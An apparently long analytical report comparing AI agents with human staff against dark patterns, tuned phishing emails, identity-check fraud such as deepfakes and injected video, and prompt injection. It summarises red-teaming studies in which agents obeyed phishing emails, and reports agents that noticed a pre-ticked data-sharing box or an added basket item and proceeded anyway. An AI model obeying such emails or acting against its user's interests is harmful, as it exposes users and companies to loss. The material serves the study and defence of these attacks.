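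A fraudster will look for the kinds of claim that the agent mishandles. Suppose there is one such kind, which makes up one claim in a million, such as those with a receipt from a particular shop in a particular date format. If these claims arrived only by chance, the company could process claims for years without seeing one. Once a fraudster finds the error, every false claim they submit will have a receipt from that shop in that format. As with KataGo, a good record in ordinary cases doesn't show how the agent will perform against someone looking for its errors.

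The test should therefore search for the worst claim, whereas a road test can sample typical trips. An operator may decide to accept a rate of one collision in a million miles, but an attacker can repeat a trick that works, so the importance of that trick depends on how fast the company can find and block it.

The contrast is only partial. People on the road also adapt, and drivers who learn that a shuttle always gives way may start to cut in front of it. Many fraudsters copy old scripts and never study their target, so last year's loss record is a reasonable forecast of losses to them. But the record can't show how a desk would fare against someone who studies it, and fraudsters will study a new agent more than clerks they already know.

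### How hard a company may attack its own staff

Testers cannot always put equal effort into attacking the agent and the clerks. They can attack a copy of the agent 8,000 times, threaten it and offer it bribes, and then delete the copy. Subjecting clerks to the same attacks would be cruel and in many places illegal. Real criminals may threaten a clerk's family, but no employer can test how the clerk would respond.

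Most researchers stay well within the limit. Tan and colleagues used invented companies and passwords that opened nothing, sent no email to a real mailbox, and deceived no one. The hospital's test emails and the app in the romance-scam experiment were also harmless.

This restraint biases the comparison in the clerks' favour. Because the agent faces a more ruthless attacker than the clerks do, a higher success rate against it may reflect only the difference in treatment. The company can correct for part of this by attacking the agent in two rounds. In the first, the attacker uses only methods that the company would also allow against clerks, such as false stories, forged receipts and polite persistence. The company compares the agent with the clerks on this round alone. In the second, the attacker can use any method against the agent. The second result helps the company set limits for the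 agent, but there is no equivalent result for the clerks to compare it with.

The company can also test volunteers, who can agree to harsher treatment than an employer could impose without warning. But volunteers know that a test is coming, so they will be more alert than usual, which again makes the clerks look more secure than they are. As a compromise, the company can tell staff that tests will happen at some point in the year without giving dates. This works only if the company uses the results to judge the desk and doesn't punish individuals, because clerks who fear punishment will refuse honest customers to be safe.

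Bribery and threats need a different approach. With a manager's permission, a tester can play a corrupted clerk and approve false claims until someone notices, so nobody has to be tempted or frightened. This shows how much a bribed clerk could take before the supervisor or the auditor caught them, which is the figure needed to work out the worst plausible loss, although it doesn't show how many clerks would accept a bribe.

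## What happens when people and AI agents face the same deceptions?

Researchers can ask volunteers to shop on a misleading website, although an employer can't threaten staff to see how they react. At least three teams have sent people and AI agents through the same websites and counted how often each went wrong. All three used dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices against their interests. For example, a shop might add a warranty to the basket and hope that the customer doesn't remove it. In these experiments, the agent works for the customer and the company does the deceiving, which reverses the roles at the refund desk.

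### Shoppers and agents on live websites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) contains 313 tasks on 55 real shopping, travel and news sites. A browser extension added a dark pattern to a page as it loaded, such as a fake order button with a small "Sponsored" label on a pizza chain's site.

The 29 participants were well educated, with a median age of 25, and all shopped online at least once a week. The researchers described the study as a simulated shopping experiment and explained its purpose only afterwards. When asked, 25 of the 29 said they thought the pop-ups and offers came from the websites themselves.

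Three of the five agents used Browser Use, open-source software that lets a language model operate a browser, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents, which work only from screenshots.

People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns. The GPT-5 agent avoided 68.3%, and the other agents avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. There was no statistically detectable overall difference between people and agents, but this doesn't show that they performed equally well. People met only about 300 dark patterns in all, so the study could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points.

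| Dark pattern | How it works | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Puts a fee behind a line of text | 17.6% | 8.3% to 14.7% |
| Preselection | Ticks a paid extra in advance | 44.1% | 13.3% to 36.7% |
| Trick wording | Uses double negatives | 46.7% | 34.1% to 52.3% |
| Disguised ad | Makes an advert look like a normal button | 60.0% | 45.2% to 83.9% |
| Confirm shaming | Makes refusal sound foolish or selfish | 85.3% | 82.9% to 97.1% |
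| Pop-up ad | Interrupts with an offer | 86.2% | 65.5% to 100% |
| Fake social proof | Invents popularity | 90.9% | 92.6% to 93.9% |
| Forced action | Makes an optional step look compulsory | 91.7% | 82.9% to 91.7% |
| False hierarchy | Makes the shop's choice more prominent | 100% | 95.2% to 100% |

All five agents did worse than people on hidden information and preselection. With about 34 encounters per type of deception, though, no difference between people and any one agent on any one type was statistically significant.

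The software around the model made a large difference for two types of deception. In Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 93.1% of pop-up ads but only 46.7% of disguised ads. In Anthropic's own agent, it avoided 65.5% of pop-up ads and 83.9% of disguised ads. Guo and colleagues suggest that Browser Use helps the model find a faint close button by giving it the page's code as well as a picture. They suggest it does worse on disguised ads because Browser Use draws a box around each button, and the box can leave out the word "Advertisement" printed just above. A company that tests a model in one agent therefore can't assume the result holds in another.

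### A second experiment with the opposite result

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that people resisted dark patterns much better than AI agents did. They wrote 600 tasks for websites they had generated and 100 for archived copies of real websites. They paid 200 people, recruited online, to attempt the tasks, and didn't mention dark patterns to them. These participants made 1,600 attempts in total.

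The dark patterns worked on people in 31.0% of attempts on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. For the six main agents, the rates were 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated sites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The paper's summary gives the agents' rate as over 70%, but only one agent exceeded that on the real sites, compared with four on the generated sites. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

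The gap between people and agents was widest for obstruction and social proof. Obstruction, which puts obstacles in the way of what the user wants, worked on people 44% of the time and on agents 86% to 100%. Social proof worked on people 18% of the time and on agents 60% to 94%. The gap was smaller for sneaking, which includes adding items to the basket. It worked on people 55% of the time, slightly more often than on the best agent (50%).

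Dark patterns worked more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had more room to reason. They succeeded in 38.5% of tasks when it could use 256 tokens of reasoning, and in 71.2% when it could use 16,384. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that model B would soon be gone forever. With the smaller limit, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another model. With the larger limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and bought model B. Part of the overall rise may be because the agent also completed more tasks with the larger limit, and an agent that gets further into a website encounters more dark patterns.

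Warnings made GPT-5 less likely to fall for dark patterns, but it still did so more often than people who had received no warning. Adding a general description of dark patterns to its instructions reduced its rate from 70.8% to 60.3%, and naming the type present on the site reduced it to 39.4%. The second test assumed a detector that always identified the type correctly, but the real detectors that Cuvin and colleagues tried missed the dark pattern in about three tasks out of ten.

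### Why the two experiments disagree

People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both experiments (32.5% in the first, 31.0% and 33.4% in the second), but the rates for agents were 32% to 38% in the first and 55% to 79% in the second.

Some of this could be due to the choice of agents. Four of the six in the second experiment used simple software written for research. In an appendix, Cuvin and colleagues tested the two computer-use agents that Guo and colleagues had used, on 60 tasks each. The dark patterns worked on Anthropic's agent 46.6% of the time and on OpenAI's 41.7%, much closer to the human rate. But these rates include tasks the agents failed outright, which were 28% and 38% of the total. If the dark pattern had no effect in any of the failed runs, leaving them out would raise the rates to about 64% and 68%. The choice of agent may therefore explain much less than the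 appendix suggests.

Another difference in scoring is that Guo and colleagues counted hidden information as a failure if the shopper never clicked on the line about an extra fee, even though some shoppers might have been willing to pay it. Almost everyone failed, which could have made people and agents look alike. But without that type, people avoided an average of 76% of the deceptions across the other eight types and the agents avoided 72% to 78%, so this rule doesn't explain the similarity.

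The most likely main cause is that the two experiments used different tricks. Both teams tested "social proof", but they meant different things by it. In the first experiment, a line about other customers appeared beside a button for a free trial that the user had not asked for, and the agent only had to decline. In the second, claims about popularity and customer testimonials were relevant to choosing a product. An agent looking for the best air fryer has some reason to consider other buyers' opinions, so the trick is harder to separate from the task. The first experiment also had no close equivalent of obstruction, the type of trick that worked on agents most often. Running the same agents on both sets of tasks would show how much the tricks matter.

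GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first experiment but fell for more than twice as many dark patterns as they did in the second. The same model could therefore meet the parity standard on one set of deceptions and fail it on the other, so a company applying the standard needs to test its agent on the deceptions the agent will face in use.

### When a person supervises the agent

A third experiment added a supervisor. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern, and first ran six agents on them. The agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16. OpenAI's Operator fell for none, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user in the other five.

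Some agents noticed a problem and carried on. Two of them recorded that a box for sharing personal data was already ticked, and left it ticked. On a site that slipped an extra item into the basket, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the duplicate and checked out anyway, whereas 70% of the people who did the task on their own corrected the order. Agents also avoided some dark patterns by luck, without mentioning them, for instance by taking the first item with a reasonable price. They may not avoid them on a website with a different layout.

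The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that it helped in ten, made no difference in four and did harm in two, though only about 11 people did each task in each condition. With each dark pattern weighted equally, people avoided 72% of them when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent.

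It is hard to credit the supervisors with this gain, because Operator was the most careful of the six agents and had fallen for none of the deceptions in the first phase. Supervisors did worst on three tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask them, and asking before a risky step only helps if the person gives a safe answer. In one of these tasks, the site made registration look compulsory, and only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone.

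Supervisors also noticed less than when they worked alone. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% alone, and several looked only at the item the agent had picked. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. These supervisors watched one short recording at a time and had nothing else to do, so a busy supervisor at the refund desk would probably notice even less.

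### An agent's failure rate without a human one

Many tests of agents include no people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes TrickyArena, a test environment with four imitation websites and 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. Six agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern.

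The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that it had no human baseline. They wrote that the agents' failures are perhaps less concerning if people fall for these dark patterns about as often. Without that baseline, nobody can say whether a 41% failure rate meets the parity standard.

Ersoy and colleagues agreed, and explained why they had not used a human failure rate from earlier studies. Those studies used different websites, tasks and dark patterns, so their rates would not be comparable. In the live-website experiment, people's failure rate ranged from zero to 82% depending on the type of trick, which supports this caution. A proper baseline would need participants who match the population in age, education, employment and internet use. The study would also have to deceive them without making them more suspicious than they are at home. The researchers left this for later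 work.

A human baseline would need to record whether the person finished the task as well as whether the trick worked. Agent-E's low rate is less impressive because in 66% of runs it avoided the dark pattern but also failed the task. The researchers watched recordings of 50 such runs from the three weakest agents, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or given up before the trick could take effect. Among the tasks each agent completed, Agent-E fell for the dark pattern in 28% and Skyvern in 72%, so some of the difference remains, though Agent-E may have completed only the easier tasks.

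### Emails that adapt to the agent

The dark patterns in these experiments stayed the same no matter how the agents responded, but the attacker in the AgentPhishing test by Tan and colleagues learned from the agent's responses.

One model writes phishing emails by following a set of instructions. A second model receives counts of the emails the target agent caught and the emails it obeyed, then proposes a change to the instructions. The software keeps the change only if the next batch does better. It also discards batches that a third model rates as unrealistic. Its rules exclude commands that try to override the agent's instructions, so the attack is social engineering rather than prompt injection. A typical email thanks a colleague for test results and then asks for a password or access code to finish the job.

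All six agents had handled the old public emails safely, but their results differed widely when each was tested on about a dozen phishing emails tuned to it.

| Agent | Phishing emails caught | Phishing emails obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |

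An agent can miss an email without obeying it, and GPT-5.4 did not obey most of the emails it missed. Obeying an email is therefore a better measure of loss than missing one. "Caught" is also a generous label, because it includes emails that the agent only archived or ignored.

Gemini's perfect score did not hold against emails tuned to Qwen3.7-Plus, of which it caught 64% and obeyed 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all of the roughly 70 emails in the six sets. If those were independent trials, its true failure rate against emails of this kind would be below about 4%, but that is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker with a larger budget.

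Tan and colleagues also tested nine agents that the software had not been tuned to. Five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, resisted well. The other four did badly, and one of them, Qwen-Max, obeyed 10 of 11 emails written with a general set of instructions. GPT-5.6 caught all 11 phishing emails in that batch but also reported five of the nine harmless ones as phishing. A refund desk that performed this way would lose little to fraud, but it would lose a lot of business by treating more than half of its honest customers as fraudsters.

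The most effective emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way. When the researchers rewrote the general instructions to rely on authority and urgency instead, the emails no longer worked against either agent they tried, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The caller who posed as a police officer to restaurant managers had relied on authority, so agents and people may have different weak points. The test included no people, so we can't use it to confirm this, or to determine whether Qwen3.7-Plus is worse than an office worker at resisting these emails or whether Claude Sonnet 5 is better.

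### Human figures taken from other studies

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) compares failure rates above 97% for email agents with rates of about 9% to 20% for people in simulated phishing tests. It takes the human range from Verizon and another study.

The 97% figure comes from one older model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions that emphasised efficiency. With instructions that prioritised security, the same model let through less than 1% of the phishing emails. Litvak tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions, and the comparison sets one of the worst of these 110 combinations against typical results for people. Someone using the security-first result instead could just as easily argue that the agent was at least nine times as secure as people.

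The emails differed too, and the California hospital's tests showed how much the choice of message matters. Litvak chose malicious links on trusted hosting services, because these are harder to detect, and had a model write a message around each one. An agent can reach a failure rate of zero by blocking every link, so false alarms matter as well. The human figures leave them out, because a click rate doesn't measure how many genuine links people are afraid to open.

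The comparison between sets of instructions is much stronger evidence, because the model and the emails stayed the same. It suggests that a retailer could weaken its refund agent with one sentence about clearing the queue quickly. More precise instructions can also backfire. The best set told models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. Models using it caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of genuine ones. But when the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender address and the link, detections under this kind of instruction fell by up to half.

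### From manipulative shops to theft

None of these six studies tests people and agents on the same attempted theft or fraud. The three that include people concern dark patterns, which Cuvin and colleagues explicitly separate from phishing. A dark pattern is part of a website's own design, while a phishing message comes from outside it. A shop that uses dark patterns generally trades under its own name and has to consider consumer law. It usually wants a little extra money or data from each of many customers. A thief, by contrast, can lie about who they are and take everything the victim can access.

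The results may overstate how well the agents compare with people, for two reasons. Participants were shopping in a simulation and might have read the small print more carefully if they had been spending their own money. The dark patterns were also mostly of kinds that companies had developed for human shoppers. A real attacker could design pages for agents, for example with hidden text, and an agent that does as well as people against ordinary dark patterns could do much worse on those pages.

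Testing older models may have biased the results the other way. The newest model in the three comparisons with people was GPT-5, from August 2025, and some later models did well against Tan and colleagues' tuned emails.

The agents that noticed a ticked box or a duplicate item and carried on were putting the task ahead of the user's interests. This weakness could plausibly carry over to fraud, though none of these studies tested that. A refund agent might notice that a receipt looks odd and pay anyway because its job is to process claims.

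The tuned emails would be a good starting point for a direct test, because a person could read and act on everything in them. Researchers could tune one set against an agent and another against consenting office workers, with the same budget for each, and send both sets to the agent and the workers.

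## How are automated identity checks compared with checks in person?

European law has compared remote identity checks with in-person ones since 2014. These checks matter most for qualified certificates, digital credentials that let someone sign documents with the legal effect of a handwritten signature. An impostor who gets one in a victim's name can sign contracts as the victim. Traditionally, the applicant took a passport to an office, where an officer examined it and compared the photograph with the person. Today the applicant may film their face and passport with a phone instead, and software may make some or all of the decision.

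### Equivalent to an undefined check

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, required providers to verify an applicant's identity before issuing a qualified certificate. They could do this in person, or rely on an electronic identity or certificate that was based on an in-person check. The regulation also allowed other methods that a member state recognised, if they gave "equivalent assurance in terms of reliability to physical presence". An independent assessor had to confirm the equivalence.

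This was a legally binding parity standard. It went further than the Council of Europe's 2004 recommendation on e-voting, because someone had to check each claim of equivalence. It covered any remote method, whether a person or software made the decision.

In *Remote Identification and Verification Methods under eIDAS*, Lacroix (2020) spoke for a team at ETSI, the standards organisation whose rules these providers follow. She pointed out that nobody had defined physical presence, the baseline for the comparison. There were no requirements for the quality of the identity documents, the competence of the person checking them or the procedure that person followed. Equivalence was therefore "up to subjective judgement".

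Checks in person varied in rigor. One officer might examine a modern passport under an ultraviolet lamp, while another glanced at a worn paper identity card. An assessor could approve a weak remote method by comparing it with the glance, or reject a good one by comparing it with the ultraviolet examination. The retailer has a manual for its refund desk, so it can choose as its baseline either the written process or the one staff follow in practice. The in-person check that eIDAS used as its baseline had no common written version.

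### What ETSI wrote down

ETSI's specification for identity checks, TS 119 461, sets minimum requirements for both in-person and remote checks. ETSI did this instead of measuring how well in-person checks work and requiring remote ones to match. It published the first version in July 2021 (ETSI, 2021) and the current version, V2.1.1, in February 2025 (ETSI, 2025).

The specification has two levels. Baseline should give a "substantial" level of confidence, and Extended a "high" one. A provider that claims Baseline must plan for a skilled attacker with significant resources, and one that claims Extended must plan for a highly skilled attacker.

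| Where the applicant is | Who checks the document | Who compares the face | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an office | Officer, by eye | Officer | Extended |
| In an office, at a kiosk | Software, from the chip | Software, with an officer nearby | Extended |
| On a live video call | Officer, by eye | Officer | Baseline |
| On a live video call | Software from the chip, or software and officer together | Officer, with or without software | Extended |
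| Filmed without supervision | Officer, by eye, afterwards | Officer | Baseline |
| Filmed without supervision | Software from the chip, or software and officer together | Software and officer | Extended |
| Filmed without supervision | Software, from the chip | Software | Extended |

An officer who checks a printed passport by eye can reach the Extended level in an office but only Baseline over video. Software working alone can reach Extended remotely, but only by reading the chip in the passport or identity card. The issuing state digitally signs the chip's data, so the software can verify the signature instead of judging from a video whether a hologram is genuine. Full automation therefore replaces the officer's visual inspection with a cryptographic check, which is a bigger change than having a machine do the same inspection.

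The levels also show how loosely assessors could interpret the 2014 rule. The rule requires a remote method to be equivalent to physical presence, and ETSI considers Baseline sufficient for such a method. But ETSI's requirements for in-person checks are the same at Baseline and Extended, so an in-person check that meets the specification reaches Extended. A remote method could therefore count as equivalent to a check that ETSI ranks above it.

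Human checkers now have a defined procedure. They need training before they compare any faces, and a refresher at least once a year. They must work through a set list of facial features, and must be given enough time and suitable working conditions. ETSI also recommends giving them tools for enlarging images.

The provider's automated comparison software must match a photograph from the identity document against an image captured during the check, and must make the decision on systems the provider controls. The provider sets its own error targets, which must be at least as good as industry best practice, and tests the software against them. ETSI gives NIST's published test results as an example of best practice. It sets no numerical limit because, it says, the technology is improving quickly.

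ETSI doesn't set a maximum error rate for officers either, but it requires every provider to state targets for how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses applicants, and to test its performance against them. This rule also covers in-person checks, which partly answers Lacroix's objection, because the baseline now has a procedure and providers must measure how well it works.

### A false face and the wrong face

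An impostor can show the camera their own face and hope to pass for the victim, or show it a copy of the victim's face. ETSI requires a separate error rate for each attack, and each rate has a counterpart for honest applicants who are wrongly rejected.

| Check | Error on an honest applicant | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Does this face match the document? | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
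| Is this a live, real face? | Share of real faces that the software classes as fakes | Share of fakes that the software classes as real |

Suppose the face comparison accepts one stranger in a million, and the detector for fakes misses one fake in ten (both figures are invented). If 1,000 impostors use their own faces, probably none will get through, but if they use convincing videos of their victims, about 100 will. Improving the face comparison would not stop any of these 100, because the software is already correct that the victim's face matches the victim's passport.

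The fakes reach the software in two ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a silicone mask or a screen replaying a video. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video into the app.

ETSI requires providers to capture the video live and defend against both attacks. A provider might ask for unpredictable head movements, or flash random patterns of light and look for their reflection on the skin. Providers must also limit how often an applicant can retry. An accredited laboratory must test the defences by the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. The Extended level requires a stricter test for injected video than Baseline does. The rules on injection tests were added to the earlier text.

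### Comparing strangers' faces

Traditional identity checks rely on people to match unfamiliar faces more accurately than they do. For *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the right person. At that 6% rate, an office would wrongly challenge 600 of every 10,000 honest applicants.

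The officers did no better than students on a similar task. Some were very accurate, but accuracy wasn't related to how long they had done the job. White and colleagues therefore recommended selecting people for their ability, which suggests that ETSI's yearly training may do little for officers who lack that ability. Fraud is also rarer in practice than in experiments, and Papesh and Goldinger found in 2014 that people miss a much larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches are uncommon.

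Software does much better with good photographs. By the mid-2020s, the best programs in NIST's tests rejected well under 1% of matching pairs of visa-quality photographs while accepting about one mismatched pair in a million. That false acceptance rate can't be compared directly with the officers' 14%, because the tests used different photographs and different kinds of mismatch. Mismatched pairs in such tests often show random strangers, whereas an impostor can look for a victim they resemble. NIST reported in 2019 that many programs' false acceptance rates varied by a factor of 10 to 100 or more between demographic groups, so an impostor's chance of success also depends on which groups the impostor and victim belong to.

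In a fairer comparison, a team led by Phillips at NIST gave people and software the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs in 2018. The score was the chance of rating a matching pair as more alike than a mismatched one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median student scored 0.68, the median forensic face examiner 0.93 and the best program 0.96. The examiners could use their usual tools and had up to three months, so an officer checking a queue of people would probably do worse.

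Automated comparison therefore meets the parity standard against ordinary officers on this part of the task, probably by a wide margin. But these studies only tested whether people and software could detect another person's face, and did not test them on fake faces.

### Morphs and deepfakes

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If an accomplice obtains a passport with such a photograph, both people may be able to use the passport. ETSI notes that this is possible because some countries let applicants bring their own photographs, and that a morph can fool both officers and software. The attack happens before the identity check begins, so it threatens in-person checks as much as remote ones.

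In 2017 Robertson, Kramer and Burton tested whether people would accept morphs, which are images that blend two faces, as a match. Viewers who had no warning accepted even blends 68% of the time. Other viewers, who were first given a brief explanation of morph fraud, accepted them 21% of the time. A smartphone's face recognition had an error rate similar to that of the informed viewers. The informed viewers may have done better because the images had visible flaws. In 2019 Kramer and colleagues used better morphs and found that people were poor at spotting them, that training helped little, and that a simple computer model did better than people.

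Automated detectors work much better on morphs made with software they were trained on. According to guidance NIST published in August 2025, the best detectors that examine a single photograph could catch almost all such morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. With unfamiliar software, the share they caught could fall below 40%. Detectors that also had a second, trustworthy photograph of the person were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90%.

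An identity check can supply that second photograph, because the provider has just filmed the applicant. ETSI points this out but only recommends morph detection, so a provider can comply fully without looking for morphs.

People also struggle to spot deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered images, video or sound. In 2024 Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and put human accuracy at about 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Software has trouble with new deepfakes too. Open-source detectors did far worse on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test built from material that circulated online that year, than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of the estimated accuracy of forensic analysts.

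These results don't show whether officers or software perform better. In most of the deepfake studies, people watched recordings and could not ask the person on screen to turn sideways or hold a hand in front of their face. The detectors had no access to the phone or the app, where a provider can look for signs of an injected video.

### Why video is a separate problem

In August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, announced that its researchers had defeated the video identification services of six providers. In the usual German process, a trained employee talks to the applicant on a video call and asks them to tilt their identity card. The researchers used open-source software and red watercolour paint to alter what the camera appeared to show. With the false identity, they gained access to a volunteer's electronic health record. Germany's digital health agency,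 gematik, then told health insurers to stop using video identification.

The process already relied on human operators, so removing AI from the decision would not have fixed this. Replacing an officer in an office with an automated remote check changes both the decision-maker and the evidence available, and this attack exploited the change in evidence. Comparing the two checks measures the combined effect of both changes. To isolate the software's contribution, a company would need to compare the software with an officer who sees the same video.

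The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, treat the video channel as a risk in itself. Their paper *Remote Identity Proofing*, published in December 2023, cites the club's attack as evidence that changing the information on a document in a video takes little effort. It says the attacks possible against an in-person check are also possible remotely, and easier to carry out. The attacker chooses the lighting, camera and frame rate, and can use poor conditions to hide flaws in a mask or a deepfake.

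Many of an identity document's security features can't be checked properly over video. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, from July 2025, explains that identity documents were designed to be inspected by hand. Over video, nobody can feel raised printing, see how ink responds to ultraviolet or infrared light, or properly examine microprint. Remote attacks are also easy to repeat, with little risk to an attacker who can hide their identity. An impostor at a passport office can make only a few visits a day, and the officer could call the police.

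ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also studied remote checks separately. Its 2022 report on attacks covers photographs, replayed videos, masks and deepfakes. An earlier ENISA list, which ETSI reproduces, includes phishing, in which the attacker gets the victim to start the process. The attacker might tell the victim that a bank needs to confirm their identity, then take control of the resulting credential. Detecting fakes doesn't stop this attack, because the face and document are both genuine. In person, the attacker would have to persuade the victim to apply at an office, where an officer could ask why they came.

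The agencies' preferred defence is to read the chip, but this has a weakness that depends on the passport. ANSSI and BSI explain that passive authentication confirms that nobody has altered the data, but an attacker who has copied the chip's data can present the copy. Active authentication or chip authentication also shows that the chip itself is present. Some countries restrict who may read the chip, usually for privacy. In Germany, according to the 2023 paper, only government services may read both the personal and the biometric data, and only after an officer has compared the holder with the printed picture.

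### People and software together

ANSSI and BSI recommend using trained operators alongside AI. An operator can judge whether the whole recording makes sense, including how the applicant behaves, which a program that only compares faces would miss. But the agencies note in their 2025 paper that injected video may fool people as well as software. They also warn of attacks on the AI, such as corrupted training data or an insider with access to the model. They want providers to repeat their security tests after every update, because an evaluation of one version may not apply to the next.

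ETSI "strongly" encourages combining people and software. How much security this adds depends on how the provider combines their results. If an officer and the software both compare the face, ETSI requires the provider to abort the check when their results differ, so an impostor has to fool both. But ETSI also lets the provider run the software first and send unclear cases to an officer. An impostor whose result is unclear then gets a second chance, with someone who may be worse than the software at matching faces. This helps honest applicants who have aged since their passport photograph was taken, but it makes the check somewhat less secure.

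The people who review an automated system's matches can also limit its accuracy. In a 2015 study, White and colleagues tested a system that searched a passport database and gave an operator a list of similar faces. Students picked the wrong face, or missed the right one, in more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, while specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The software and operator together were therefore much less accurate than tests of the software alone had implied.

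Advice from software can mislead people too. Groh and colleagues reported in 2022 that viewers judged deepfake videos more accurately after seeing a detector's prediction, but wrong predictions made their answers worse. An attacker who gets past the detector might therefore also weaken the officer's judgement. A provider could have the officer decide before seeing the software's result, though ETSI doesn't require this.

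### From equivalence to high confidence

By 2022 ETSI was proposing its specification as the technical standard for rules that the European Commission would make under a revised eIDAS (Armata, 2022).

The European Union amended the regulation in April 2024. Under the new text, as ETSI describes it, a remote method must identify a person with a "high level of confidence", and an assessor must confirm that it does. In-person checks are still allowed, but a remote method no longer has to be equivalent to them. This change replaced parity with an absolute standard, as the Council of Europe did for e-voting in 2017. The new standard doesn't set a numerical threshold either, so much depends on ETSI's detailed requirements.

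*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* makes V2.1.1 binding for qualified certificates and for qualified attestations, which are digital proofs of facts such as a professional qualification. It entered into force in August 2025, but providers have until 19 August 2027 to comply. After that date, manual checks of printed documents over video, which could satisfy the 2014 rule, will no longer be enough for these uses.

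The Commission also added a comparison with hybrid checks, which combine people and software. A provider that fully automates its checks must set targets for false acceptance and false rejection "equal to or lower than those set for hybrid use cases, when they exist". This is a parity standard for AI with a baseline that the provider can measure, but it has large gaps. The provider chooses both sets of targets, so it can set weak targets for its automated process if those for its hybrid process are also weak. A provider that has never run a hybrid process has nothing to compare with. The clause also covers only the two error rates for face comparison, so it doesn't require the automated process to be as good at catching masks or injected videos.

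A second act covers the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which people will keep official digital identity data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026), adopted in April, applies V2.1.1 to the extra remote check for people who have a less secure electronic identity and want to set up a wallet. It repeats the parity clause and is stricter in other ways. The provider must take the reference photograph from the document's chip. People whose existing electronic identity was first issued using an automated face comparison cannot use the extra remote check. This should prevent an impostor from fooling the same kind of software with the same trick at both stages.

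The act accepts either passive or active authentication of the chip. A provider that chooses passive authentication needs another way to show that the applicant has the document, since ANSSI and BSI warn that an attacker can replay copied data. The act's preamble acknowledges that nobody has established that ETSI's levels are equivalent to the assurance levels in eIDAS, so an "Extended" result does not automatically count as "high" under eIDAS.

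Methods for testing document checks are less developed than those for testing face checks. In July 2025 ANSSI and BSI could name a standard for testing defences against false faces, but not one for testing defences against false documents shown on video. The 2025 act requires a laboratory or national authority to test several of the document checks by August 2027, but does not name a test method. Two laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product, as two assessors could under the 2014 rule.

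ETSI plans to turn its technical specifications into European Standards during 2026 and 2027. Innovatrics, which sells identity-checking software, reports in its guide *ETSI TS 119 461* that the July 2026 version of the new standard, EN 319 461, was still a draft under review. Both acts refer specifically to V2.1.1, so the Commission would have to amend them before the new standard could replace that version.

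## When can an AI system not meet the standard?

Software can verify the digital signature on a passport chip, but a language model has no equivalent way to check whether a sentence in an email comes from its owner or a stranger. This matters most for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also act on private data, such as one that answers a company's email and can search its customer records.

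### Why databases have a fix and language models don't

Websites once had a problem that looks similar. Suppose customers enter an order number on the retailer's site, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type into a database command that finds the order. An attacker types a number followed by a second command, such as one that lists every customer's address, and the database carries out both. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database commands.

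The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's answer separately to fill the blank. If the answer contains a command, the database doesn't run it, however it is worded. It looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

A language model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the text of the receipt as one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for the customer's answer. Developers can put markers around the receipt and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and training gives the model only a strong tendency to ignore those instructions. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes that such methods try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make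 one.

The agent also needs some of this openness to do its job. A database never has to follow a request inside an order number, but a refund agent has to let customers' messages affect what it does, because a message like "Please pay the refund to my new card" may be genuine.

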